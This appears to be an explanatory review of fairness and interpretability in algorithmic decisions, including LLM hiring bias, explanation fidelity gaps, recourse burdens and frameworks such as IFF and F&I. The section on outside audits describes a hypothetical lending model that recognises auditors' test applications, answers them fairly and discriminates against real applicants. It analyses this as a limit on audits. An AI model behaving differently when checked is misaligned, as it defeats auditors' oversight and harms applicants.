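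Editing activations does not always work as well as it did for Karvonen and Marks. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that adding a direction to the activations beat the alternatives on every measure of dialect bias in six models, but one of those measures fell by only 7% to 21%. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tracked 67 behaviours in three models and found that changing one behaviour in this way often changed others. They could predict many of these side effects, so a lender could at least check for the most likely ones before using an edited model.

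### Equal treatment is one kind of fairness

Tests with paired résumés measure whether a model treats people alike when they differ only in apparent race or sex, which is close to individual fairness. The lender's income rule would pass such a test even though its approval rates are unequal. Likewise, a language model that no longer responds to race may still fail to meet demographic parity or equalized odds.

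*PopResume* (2026) makes the related criticism that attaching names to résumés at random breaks the real-world links between group and qualifications, so such tests cannot show how much of a disparity arises through differences in qualifications. Data on real applicants can reveal such disparities. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. They found that 25.87% of applications from Black people went to positions where the algorithms had an adverse impact on Black applicants under US employment law. Earlier research had pooled all the vendor's positions and found little adverse impact.

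People also disagree about whether a preference for a disadvantaged group is unfair. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) argue that a hiring model should favour neither group. On Binns's reasoning, someone who believes that discrimination has held a group back might conclude that its members overcame more to earn the same résumé. The midpoint edit would stop a model from taking this into account. But that is a poor defence of the preferences Karvonen and Marks found, because no employer had chosen them, they appeared or disappeared depending on details of the prompt, and the models' stated reasons concealed them.

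Disability is a harder case for equal treatment. Wang and colleagues point out that US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, not merely to treat everyone identically. An edit that hides disability from a model might remove a penalty, but it might also remove information the model needs to recommend an accommodation.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models have replaced most of those tested by Karvonen and Marks and by Arcuschin and colleagues. Gao and colleagues cover a longer period, testing 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model gave a one-word answer on 24,024 pairs of candidates with distinctively Black or white names. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white candidates. Every later model showed either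 no significant gap or a preference for Black candidates of up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

That result is encouraging but limited. The prompts named the employer but did not describe its culture or ask the model to be unusually selective, and details of that kind brought bias back in models that had seemed fair. Gao and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, so their study cannot show whether newer models give more faithful reasons.

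Telling a language model to be fair does not reliably remove bias. *RupeeBias* (2026), which tested economic guidance for people in India, found that such instructions usually reduced bias but increased it in GLM 5.1. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women in Japanese hiring tests and that instructions to be fair did not fix the problem.

The direction of bias depends on the setting and on what researchers measure. The models in the Singapore study favoured Chinese and Caucasian men. VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary of another experiment, reports that leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, and the estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions. Part of this gap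 came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. The models' written recommendations largely repeated this difference, using more words about warmth and fewer about agency for women.

Some newer systems give no reasons. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) examines "decision models" such as Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. These models choose from a list of options and attach a probability to each in a single pass, without writing reasoning first. The paper reports finding no bias measurements in the developers' documents it checked. Testing with paired applications would still work on such a model, since it requires only the model's decisions.

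## When explanations are better for some groups than for others

A lender that explains every refusal may still serve group A better than group D. Its explanations may be more faithful for group A, it may use a readable rule mainly for group A, or the changes it suggests may be easier for group A to make. Any of these can happen even if the two groups have equal approval rates.

### Faithfulness

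*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) was an early study of how the faithfulness of explanations differs between groups. It measured fidelity, the share of cases in which a simple explanatory model gives the same prediction as the black box it imitates. Suppose the lender's explanations match its model for 96% of group A and 80% of group D. The average of 88% hides that the explanation is wrong for one person in 25 in group A and one in five in group D.

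Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, then explained the models with four methods. The table shows the average difference in fidelity between groups for LIME, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law student passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 1.5 | 12.2 |
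| Patient dies in intensive care | Men and women | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendant reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME matched logistic regression more evenly across groups than it matched neural networks, probably because LIME fits linear models. With the neural network for law students, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority.

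SHAP had no fidelity gaps between groups when it used every feature, because its credits always add up to the model's output. But fidelity compares only outputs, so SHAP may still have given some people the wrong reasons. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

Unequal errors can also mislead an auditor who judges a model by its explanations. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the explanation misstates the gap in approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups. For example, if an auditor uses the income rule to summarize the secret score that approves 250 people in each group, the summary overstates group A's approval rate by 20 points and understates group D's by 20. The auditor then sees a 40-point gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap.

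Making the black box fairer did not reliably solve the problem. After the researchers reduced racial bias in the neural network for law students, the fidelity gap for a small decision tree fell from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in how well the tree separated students the network predicted would pass from those it predicted would fail rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) found gender gaps in explanations of five older language models, even when the models were trained only on unbiased data. It attributes the gaps mainly to the explanation methods.

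How much these gaps harm people is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women, and they estimated that more than 200 of 60,000 applications could be decided wrongly as a result. But they took their assumptions about how explanations affect people from experiments on a different task. In other experiments, explanations have seldom improved people's decisions.

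The explanations that language models write may also differ by group. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, told five models what decision someone had received and asked them to explain it, changing only details that signalled the person's group. Paired explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. But the statistical test ignored which person got the longer explanation. Since almost any two texts differ somewhat in length, the result would be significant even if neither group consistently got longer explanations. Comparing explanations for two names from the same group would show how much variation is normal.

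### Who gets a readable decision

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* reproduces a hybrid model for predicting reoffending. One of the model's three readable rules predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes won't reoffend. The model passes anyone the rules don't cover to a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

The paper defines a group's interpretability coverage as the share of its members who get their decision from the readable part:

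IC(g) = (members of g whom the readable rule covers) / (all members of g)

Interpretability coverage disparity (ICD) is the highest group coverage minus the lowest. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a high income and uses a black box for everyone else. Coverage is 350/500 = 70% in group A and 150/500 = 30% in group D, so the ICD is 40 points. If the black box then approves 200 low-income applicants, all from group D, both groups have a 70% approval rate, but the ICD is still 40 points.

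This measure counts every readable decision as a benefit, whether it is an approval or a refusal. In the example, the lender refuses 150 people in each group, and all 300 refusals come from the black box. The extra readable decisions in group A are all approvals, which few people need explained. If the readable rule covered only low-income applicants and refused them all, the ICD would also be 40 points, but in group D's favour. A lender that cares about people's ability to appeal should also compare coverage among refused applicants.

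The researchers trained more than 10,000 models with each of four methods, using data on defendants, incomes and employment. In several cases the ICD approached 100 points, meaning the readable part handled nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. With one method, African American defendants generally had lower coverage than other defendants. Gaps tended to be largest when the readable part covered between a quarter and three quarters of people. This is partly arithmetic, because with two groups of equal size, the gap can be at most 20 points when overall coverage is 10% but can reach 100 points when it is 50%.

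Individuals could also lose a readable decision for no good reason. If an applicant falls under the readable rule in a share q of equally good models, the paper measures the arbitrariness of that applicant's treatment as

ICA = 1 − 2 × |q − ½|

This is 0 if all the models treat the applicant the same way and 1 if they split evenly. It was highest at intermediate levels of coverage.

The researchers reduced the gap between groups by modifying two of the methods to reject any set of rules with an ICD above 5 points in the training data. Gaps also shrank on new data, with little change in accuracy or in the number of rules. Gaps in true positive rates often shrank too, but arbitrariness for individuals stayed about the same. The researchers have not yet tested whether greater coverage helps people understand their decisions.

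### The cost of changing a decision

Recourse is a way for someone to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one, such as by raising their income to the level a counterfactual explanation suggests. Many studies compare the average cost of recourse for the people a model refuses in each group. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that this ignores how many people need recourse in the first place. They multiply the average cost by the refusal rate:

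cost for group g = (average cost per refused applicant) × (1 − approval rate)

If recourse takes every refused applicant one unit of effort, the lender's original income rule looks fair by the usual measure. But averaged over all applicants, the effort is 0.3 units per person in group A and 0.7 in group D.

Some refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender is asking them to make up for its own mistake. Barrainkua and colleagues define the social burden as the cost to these people:

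burden for group g = (average cost per refused good payer) × (1 − true positive rate)

The lender refuses 75 of the 390 good payers in group A and 175 of the 310 in group D, so the burdens are 0.19 and 0.56. Equal true positive rates would not guarantee equal burdens, because the refused good payers in one group might have to change more than those in the other.

A lender could equalise burdens by making things worse for group A, so Barrainkua and colleagues instead try to reduce the burden on the worst-off group. Their method repeatedly retrains a model, giving more weight to qualified people for whom recourse is difficult. In one test on income data, it cut the burden on the worst-off racial group from 1.28 to 0.79, although the gap between groups rose from 0.01 to 0.16. Adjusting the original model to equalise true positive rates raised the worst-off group's burden to 1.55.

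Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, also found that fairer predictions do not ensure fairer recourse. They tested three ways of changing the training data on five datasets, mostly about credit. Giving more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and outcome often made predictions fairer, but it raised the average extra distance that disadvantaged groups had to cover, from 0.0076 to 0.0121 on a scale from 0 to 1.

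They recommend another method, which adds or removes training examples near the boundary between approval and refusal. The case for it is weaker than they suggest. It reduced the disadvantaged groups' extra burden on two other measures, but the methods did not differ by a statistically significant amount on those measures. On the income data, it brought men's and women's rates of favourable predictions close together, but it made women who actually had high incomes 61% to 77% more likely to get a favourable prediction than men who did.

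The method used to search for recourse had a clearer effect. Copying the nearest approved person in the data put the greatest extra burden on disadvantaged groups, while a method that could generate new profiles put almost no extra burden on them. Cavus and Yardimci suggest that copying works badly for groups with few examples in the data.

All these measures depend on how researchers define cost. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that staying in steady employment for two more years is harder for people in precarious jobs. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) finds that accounting for what each person can actually change can reveal disparities between groups defined by both race and gender. A lender that measures effort only in dollars of extra income would miss such differences.

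### Similar people and different reasons

Popoola and Sheppard propose a single condition for fair explanations. Let E(X) be the explanation a person receives, let R be the person's task-relevant features, and let G be their group. For all groups a and b and every set of relevant features r,

P(E(X) ∈ S | R = r, G = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | R = r, G = b)

for every set S of possible explanations. In words, people with the same relevant features should be equally likely to get any given explanation, whichever group they belong to. Relevant features exclude the protected attribute and its proxies, so somebody must first decide whether a feature such as income or college is a proxy.

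Their example is two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. The model approves both, but the explanations show that it rewards one applicant more for income and penalises the other more for debt. That difference would affect the outcome for other applicants. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score above zero. The applicant in group A gets +5 for income and −2 for debt, a total of 3, and the applicant in group D gets +4 and −3, a total of 1, so both get loans. If both had twice as much debt, and the penalties doubled, the totals would be 1 and −2, and only the applicant in group A would get a loan.

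The explanations in this example are useful because they reveal the difference. Giving both applicants the same vague letter would satisfy the condition but hide the difference, so the condition must be paired with a separate requirement that explanations be faithful.

A fair model can also fail the condition because of the explanation method. The income rule treats everyone with a high income alike, but the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations assigns the group feature a credit of −0.1 for an approved applicant in group D and +0.1 for one in group A. These explanations differ, so they fail the condition. The version that fills in missing features at random gives both applicants the same credits, so its explanations pass.

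### What an outside audit can establish

Popoola and Sheppard claim that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". Their argument concerns methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a lender's model could recognise an auditor's test applications and answer them as a fair model would, then discriminate against real applicants. The audit's explanations would be based only on the fair answers, so they would match those of a model that is always fair.

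As stated, the result mixes two meanings of fairness. The condition applies to explanations, so if two models' decisions are explained identically for every person, either both models meet it or both fail. The argument works only if "unfair" refers to how the model treats real applicants.

The claim also assumes that the model can distinguish an audit from ordinary use. This is plausible for LIME and SHAP, which often test artificial applicants with unlikely combinations of features. It is less plausible if an auditor secretly submits realistic applications among real ones, or checks the lender's records of actual decisions. If a model's only inputs were income and group, an auditor could test all four combinations and would know the model's complete behaviour, provided the lender had to use that same model for everyone. The claim is therefore a good reason not to treat clean explanations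 as proof of fairness, but it does not show that every outside audit must fail.

Access to the model's internals would help an auditor detect cheating. They could read the scoring formula and see the heavier penalty for debt in group D and any instruction to treat test cases differently. They would still have to confirm that the lender uses the same model for real applicants.

Each applicant belongs to only one group, so nobody observes the explanation the same person would have received as a member of the other. Changing only the group on a test application does not reveal it if group membership also affects income, and the same difficulty arises with counterfactual fairness. A causal model could supply the change in income, but it would not expose a lender that cheats during audits. Popoola and Sheppard accept that, without causal assumptions, even inspecting a model's internals cannot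 establish what explanation the person would have received in the other group.

### Whether unequal explanations matter when outcomes are fair

Fair approval rates can include many individual mistakes, and unequal explanations can make outcomes unequal by helping one group correct more of those mistakes than another. Suppose the secret score approves 250 people in each group and wrongly refuses 25 in each because of errors in their files. Refusal letters give the real reason to 24 of the 25 in group A but only 20 of the 25 in group D. If everyone with an accurate letter appeals successfully, group A ends up with 274 loans and group D with 270.

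Explanations also affect what people can do later. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for an equal ability to understand explanations and act on them. They contrast telling someone that their credit score is insufficient with telling them that 50 more points would change the decision. Both statements can be true, but the second gives the person a target. Anyone who considers informational fairness part of justice can also object to giving one group worse explanations, even if nobody loses a loan as a result.

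However, a gap in explanation quality may harm nobody. Approved applicants rarely need to appeal, and someone who cannot change the relevant facts gains little from a precise account of them. Developers could also close a gap by making the better explanations worse. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest it may be better to choose the explanation method that is most faithful for the worst-served group, even if some inequality remains. If money is limited, correcting the 50 faulty files would do more good than making the letters about them equally accurate.

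The case for equal quality is strongest when people depend on an explanation to correct a mistake or qualify next time. The lender would therefore compare the letters sent to refused applicants, and ask people in both groups whether they can identify the reason and know how to challenge it. Average fidelity across all 1,000 applicants could look equal even if the explanations for group D's refusals were much worse.

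## Two frameworks that join fairness and interpretability

A refusal letter usually explains how an applicant's details led to the decision. Deepak P and colleagues want decision-makers to also be able to explain why the decision is fair. Their first framework, Interpretability for Fairness (IFF), sets out what an explanation of fairness must contain. Their second, Fairness and Interpretability (F&I), calls for both a fair decision and an ordinary explanation of how it was reached, and allows an explanation of fairness instead only when nobody can provide both. The idea behind the frameworks comes from healthcare, where officials have to refuse treatments that patients want and justify the refusals.

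### Accountability for reasonableness

No health system can pay for every treatment that would do some good, and people who want to ration fairly disagree about how to do it. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, describes three conflicts that the philosopher Norman Daniels treats as typical. How far should officials favour the sickest patients when treating others would produce more health overall? When should small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few? How should officials balance giving everyone a fair chance of treatment against spending the money where it achieves most? Daniels thinks theories of justice are too general to answer these questions.

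Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin therefore asked when a patient who disagrees with a refusal has good reason to accept it as legitimate. Their answer, a procedure called accountability for reasonableness, rests on the premise that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for testing it in the English health service.

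*Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels and Sabin, 2008) summarizes the four conditions of the framework of that name. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and the grounds for them (publicity). The people affected must be able to agree that those grounds are relevant (relevance). People must be able to challenge decisions, and decision-makers must revise them in light of new evidence and arguments (revision and appeals). Finally, somebody must make sure that decision-makers meet the other three conditions (enforcement).

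A decision can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict, which people can accept after a fair trial even if they think the jury got it wrong.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the drugs the health service must cover, has adopted the approach. According to Badano, NICE first estimates what a drug costs for each extra year of life, adjusted for the quality of that year. If the drug is poor value by that measure, NICE may still recommend it for other reasons, for example because the disease is severe or the patients are children.

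Badano has two objections to the relevance condition. One is that it allows officials to rely heavily on total benefits. Suppose officials could fund either ten more years of life for one patient or one more week each for 1,000 patients. The weeks add up to about 19 years, so officials who maximise the total would let the one patient die, even though each of the others would otherwise lose only a week.

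The other objection is that the condition allows many relevant reasons but includes no rule for weighing them. Officials then have to rely on intuition, which nobody else can inspect, so they can give in to pressure without admitting it. In 2005, newspapers and patient groups campaigned for wider use of the breast cancer drug Herceptin before regulators had assessed its safety for early-stage patients. One local health authority resisted at first, then reversed its decision after the health secretary met its staff.

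Badano suggests replacing relevance with "full acceptability". Decision-makers would have to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. A person is reasonable if they are committed to finding decisions that everyone with the same commitment can accept. Since rationing always disappoints somebody, decision-makers would have to choose the option that is most acceptable to the person who likes it least. Badano, following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, looks for that option by comparing people two at a time. In the example, the patient facing death has a stronger claim than any one of the 1,000, so that patient gets the treatment.

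A reason would count only if it could form the basis of some individual's claim. Badano thinks this might exclude, for example, the extra weight NICE gives to innovative drugs. Full acceptability is a proposal for further research, and Badano leaves some hard cases open, such as when a large group's claims are weaker than a small group's but still serious.

### Applying the approach to algorithms

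*Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* argues that choosing a fairness measure is the same kind of problem. An algorithm generally cannot satisfy every measure at once, and different measures protect different people. In the COMPAS dispute, judges wanted to know how many of the defendants rated high-risk would reoffend, while defendants cared about their chance of being rated high-risk by mistake. Wong concludes that the choice is more political than technical, so developers should not make it alone.

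Wong keeps the four conditions but makes two of them more demanding. Under publicity, a company must also tell the public in everyday language what its algorithm will do and which groups will gain or lose. Otherwise, its use of the algorithm is illegitimate. Wong also replaces relevance with full acceptability, which focuses on the people an algorithm harms, especially the most vulnerable. The lender could not justify its decision to a refused applicant in group D merely by saying that its rule is efficient overall.

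Putting the matter to a vote would not be enough. Wong discusses a project in which members of the public voted on which features an algorithm could fairly use, and objects that it added up their preferences without any real exchange of reasons. People learn from one another's reasons, and listening to those who end up losing is a way of respecting them.

Binns (2017) makes the related argument, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, that people who use algorithms to make decisions owe those affected a justification. Binns bases the standard for a good justification on public reason, the democratic ideal that justifications should appeal to principles all reasonable people can accept.

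### Interpretability for Fairness

Wong's conditions mainly govern the choice of a policy. IFF also covers the individual decisions made under it, and it has two conditions:

1. The decision-maker states its fairness values, and the trade-offs between them, in plain language without technical terms.
2. It shows how each decision follows from those values.

The result is a fairness explanation. Suppose the lender refuses a low-income applicant under its original income rule. A SHAP or counterfactual explanation would point to the applicant's income. A fairness explanation might read: "We think it is fairest to treat people with the same income alike, whichever group they belong to, even though this means fewer loans for group D. Your income is low, and only half of people with low incomes repay, so we refused everyone with a low income."

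The applicant can now dispute the policy as well as the facts. A member of group D might reply that the other half do repay, or that employers pay group D unfairly. Vredenburgh's normative explanation, which states a rule and the main reasons for it, is similar but covers reasons of every kind.

The table compares IFF with the approaches it builds on or resembles.

| Condition | Daniels and Sabin | Wong | IFF |
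|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish decisions and the grounds for them | Also explain in everyday language who gains and who loses | State fairness values and trade-offs in plain language |
| Relevance | Give reasons that people affected can agree are relevant | Give reasons that every reasonable person can accept | Show how each decision follows from the stated values |
| Revision and appeals | Required | Required | Left out |
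| Enforcement | Required | Required, through public regulation | Left out |

Under IFF, the lender chooses the values. The income rule and a policy of equal approval rates can each meet both of IFF's conditions. An applicant who gets a clear fairness explanation therefore learns how the lender defines fairness, but others may not share that definition.

### Fairness and Interpretability

F&I asks for more. People should get a fair decision together with an explanation that a reasonable person would accept, and a fairness explanation is a fallback. For the lender, the procedure would run as follows:

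1. State in plain language what counts as fair and what the lender will give up to achieve it.
2. Look for a policy that is fair by those values and also allows a reasonable explanation of each applicant's result.
3. If there is one, adopt it and give those explanations.
4. If there is none, keep to the fair policy. Tell the applicants concerned that the lender cannot give them both a fair decision and an ordinary explanation, and give them a fairness explanation instead.

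The order is lexical, meaning the lender may use the fallback only when it cannot meet both demands, however much time or money the fallback would save. When the demands conflict, the lender keeps the fair decision and gives up the ordinary explanation. This ranking is a moral choice, and someone who thinks an unexplained refusal wrongs the applicant might prefer a slightly less fair policy that the lender could explain to everyone.

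### Equal approvals for both groups

Suppose the lender has money for 500 loans and decides that fairness requires giving 250 to each group. It knows only whether each applicant's income is high or low. In group A, it draws lots to choose 250 of the 350 high-income applicants. In group D, it approves all 150 high-income applicants and draws lots to choose 100 of the 350 low-income ones.

About 410 of the 500 borrowers would repay, compared with 450 under the income rule, so the lender would have about 40 more defaults. Approval rates are now equal, and true positive rates are nearly equal, at 58% in group A and 60% in group D. But predictive parity fails, because 90% of borrowers in group A repay and only 74% in group D.

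The table shows the 500 applicants whom the lender refuses.

| Refused applicants | Number | Chance of a loan with a high income | Other people with the same income who got loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 100 | They already have a high income | 250 in group A and 150 in group D |
| Group A, low income | 150 | 71% | 100 in group D |
| Group D, low income | 250 | 100% | 100 in group D |

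Income is a reasonably good explanation for the refused applicants in group D. Any of them would have been certain to get a loan if they had had a high income, and the lender can add that it drew lots among people with low incomes for 100 loans.

It does not work for group A. A refused applicant with a high income can point to 100 people who earned less and still got loans. For the 150 refused applicants with low incomes, income is a true but incomplete explanation, because they had no chance of a loan while people in group D with the same income had a 29% chance. The lender can't properly explain any of the 250 refusals in group A without mentioning group.

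F&I requires the lender to look for a better policy before settling for this one. With the rent records from the earlier example, the lender could approve the 250 reliable low-income applicants and allocate the other 250 loans by lottery among all high-income applicants. Each group would still get 250 loans on average. The lender could tell a refused high-income applicant that people with good rent records were more certain to repay and that it had allocated the remaining loans by lottery. That explanation is true and doesn't depend on the applicant's group, so the lender would not need the fallback.

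If the lender has no such records, it owes the refused high-income applicant in group A a fairness explanation. After telling the applicant that income alone cannot explain the result, it might write:

> We give each group half of our 500 loans because we believe employers have unfairly held down incomes in group D, and we accept that about 40 more borrowers will fail to repay. You and 349 other people in group A earn enough to qualify, but we had only 250 loans for group A. We drew lots and did not draw your name, although we lent to 100 people in group D who earn less than you.

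### Whether the applicant must accept the explanation

Full acceptability is one way to test this letter. Under it, the lender could not appeal to equal approval rates for their own sake, because a group's approval rate is not any individual's claim. The lender would have to compare the refused applicant with a low-income person in group D who got a loan.

Both want a loan, and the applicant in group A is more likely to repay it. The person in group D may have a stronger claim for other reasons, such as having fewer places to borrow or having lost income through discrimination. Suppose, as before, that discrimination has held back 200 of the 350 low-income applicants in group D. If the lender draws 100 names from those 350, on average 57 will be people who would otherwise have had a high income. These people can tell the refused applicant that they, too, would have qualified if employers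 had treated them fairly, but the other 43 cannot. If the gap came from the lender's own choice of where to advertise, none of the 100 could say this.

A reasonable person therefore doesn't have to accept the letter as it stands. It gives no evidence for its claim that employers are to blame, and even if they are, the policy helps many people who have no personal claim to redress. The lender would have a much better case if it had good evidence of discrimination and no practical way to find out whom it had affected. I would still expect reasonable people to disagree, because some will think that a private lender should not put one group of applicants at a disadvantage to make up for what employers did to another.

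The applicant might still accept the decision as legitimate, as people accept a court verdict they disagree with. But a court has recognised authority, open hearings and a route of appeal. The lender has none of these unless someone provides them, and IFF omits the two conditions that would do the most to provide them.

The policy may also be unlawful, because it explicitly uses each applicant's group. A good process cannot make up for this, and Daniels and Sabin treat non-discrimination as a limit on what any process may decide. The lender should therefore check the law first, before asking whether anyone would find the explanation reasonable. An honest letter would also be evidence against the lender in court, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

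### Who counts as reasonable

Both frameworks inherit problems from the work of Daniels and Sabin. Wong reports the criticism that they never define "fair-minded" people and explain the idea only by comparing such people to footballers, who accept the rules because the rules make for a better game. According to *The ethical canary*, critics also find it unclear which reasons count as relevant, and health officials have had trouble applying the relevance condition.

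Badano's definition of a reasonable person is more exact, but it describes a motive. Two people can both seek terms that everyone could accept and still disagree about whether group D's incomes result from injustice. If the lender decides who is reasonable, it can dismiss anyone who objects.

The lender could instead show draft explanations to people from both groups, ask for their objections, and publish its replies. Counting how many people accept an explanation would not be enough, since earlier experiments found that people can trust even empty explanations. The lender would have to respond to what people say, as Wong recommends. In healthcare, *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* considers whether such assemblies could help give decisions this kind of legitimacy.

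People would still disagree about values. IFF makes this disagreement explicit, so an applicant who rejects the lender's values at least knows what to argue against, but neither of its conditions resolves the disagreement. Wong's approach relies on public deliberation to resolve it, but people disagree about procedures too. Wong accepts that deliberation may exclude those who don't put their views as formal arguments, and that pressure to agree can suppress differences. A full version of the approach would also have to settle whose views count and which questions are open to debate.

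### Plain language without appeals

The ban on technical terms keeps companies from hiding behind jargon, but plain words can be vague. A lender could say "We treat both groups equally" about the income rule, because people with the same income get the same decision, or about the parity policy, because the groups get the same number of loans. An applicant could not tell from that sentence which policy the lender had adopted.

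The lender could solve much of this problem by using numbers to describe its parity policy in three plain sentences: "We lend to half of the applicants in each group. Among people who would repay, we lend to about 58% in group A and 60% in group D. Among people who get a loan, about 90% in group A and 74% in group D repay." These sentences cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity without naming them. Counterfactual fairness would be harder to describe this way because it depends on a causal model. Auditors also need the exact definitions, which the lender could publish separately.

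The lack of an appeals process matters more. Suppose the lender replaces its rule with an opaque model and adjusts the results so that each group gets 250 loans. A fairness explanation could cover why the lender balances approvals between groups, but might not mention the wrong income figure that led to an applicant's refusal. The applicant would not know what needed correcting and would have nobody to ask. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues more generally that one can assess the harms of such systems only in the organisations that use them, because an algorithm's statistical properties reveal little about what happens to people. If two lenders sent the same letters, the one that investigated complaints would treat its applicants far better.

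Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactual explanations and transparency about a system are both supposed to empower people but make them dependent on experts and officials. A fairness explanation carries the same risk, because the applicant has to trust the lender's account of its values, its figures and the lottery unless an outside body checks them.

### How often the lender would need the fallback

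F&I treats the fairness explanation as an exception, but the parity policy requires one for 250 of the 500 refusals, even though the lender considers only two facts about each applicant. Someone who didn't count a lottery as an explanation would want a fairness explanation for the other 250 as well. With an opaque model, it may be impossible to give a faithful ordinary explanation of any decision. A company could choose such a model, declare that it can't meet both demands, and send everyone a statement of its values.

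To define "cannot", F&I needs a rule for how much accuracy a developer must give up to use a fair model that people can read. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the most accurate decision tree that keeps the gap between groups within a chosen limit. People can read these trees, but for the same limit, the trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. The fallback will be common if any loss of accuracy excuses the developer. But if no loss does, the framework may require much worse predictions in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

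Philosophers disagree about that trade-off. Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI, because doctors have long prescribed drugs such as aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work. On that view, the fallback does patients little harm. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) reply in *“Just” accuracy?* that accuracy serves fair outcomes, but a fair procedure also requires accountability, transparency and safeguards against bias. Using liver transplant allocation as their example, they argue that an algorithm nobody can explain makes the procedure unfair.

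Rueda and colleagues have the better argument when people compete for something scarce. A drug that works helps the patient who takes it, whereas an allocation algorithm puts one patient ahead of another, and the patient ranked lower can reasonably ask why. Telling that patient that the hospital values equal access would not answer the question. A fairness explanation can justify an algorithm's aims, but only an explanation of the ranking can show whether the algorithm served those aims in a particular case.

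The lender could at least make overuse of the fallback visible by publishing the share of refusals that relied on it, the alternative policies it tried, and how much each would have reduced fairness or accuracy. A regulator could then ask, for example, why the lender had not collected rent records.

### Methods that supply some of the parts

Deepak P and colleagues offer principles and leave it to others to turn them into a working system. Several methods developed for other purposes could supply some of the parts. Jo and colleagues' trees would help with the second step of F&I, the search for a policy that is both fair and easy to explain. The method in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) would also help with this step. It removes the links between protected attributes and the other features, trains a decision tree on the result, and translates the tree's rules back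 into the original features. It deals with features one at a time, so a combination of them might still reveal someone's group.

Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors*, come closer to a fairness explanation. Many methods make a neural network fairer by converting each person's features into a new set of numbers that carries little information about group. Those numbers mean nothing to a reader. Cerrato and colleagues instead have the network calculate a correction for each original feature. If x is the list of an applicant's features and w the list of corrections, the model makes its decision from

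z = x + w

Suppose an applicant in group D earns $30,000 and the network's correction for income is +$4,000. The lender can tell the applicant that it treated their income as $34,000. Cerrato and colleagues modified four existing methods in this way and found a negligible loss of fairness or performance. They designed the approach for tables with a modest number of features, so it does not cover text or images.

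A correction shows what the model changed but doesn't justify the change. The network produces the $4,000 figure because it helps hide the applicant's group. That figure may not match what discrimination cost group D, let alone what it cost this applicant. To turn the correction into a fairness explanation, the lender would have to explain why it adjusts incomes and justify the amount.

The lender would also need to test whether such explanations work. It could randomly give some refused applicants an ordinary explanation and others a fairness explanation, then ask them to describe the policy in their own words and say what they would argue on appeal. Applicants who could do both would have an explanation they could use, even if they still thought the policy was wrong.

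## Where general AI ethics principles place the two demands

Official statements on ethical AI are mostly lists of principles, not procedures like F&I. They usually name fairness and interpretability separately, with interpretability under a heading such as "transparency" or "explicability", and give little guidance on what to do when the two conflict.

### Justice as a goal and explicability as a means

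*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compares six prominent recent lists of AI principles to see whether they agree. The lists, which include ones from a UK parliamentary committee and the engineers' association IEEE, contain 47 principles in total. Four principles from medical ethics cover most of them: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Floridi and Cowls add a fifth, explicability.

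Justice in this scheme includes ending unfair discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and protecting systems of mutual support such as social insurance. Explicability combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). All six lists include some form of explicability, and all except the IEEE's include justice.

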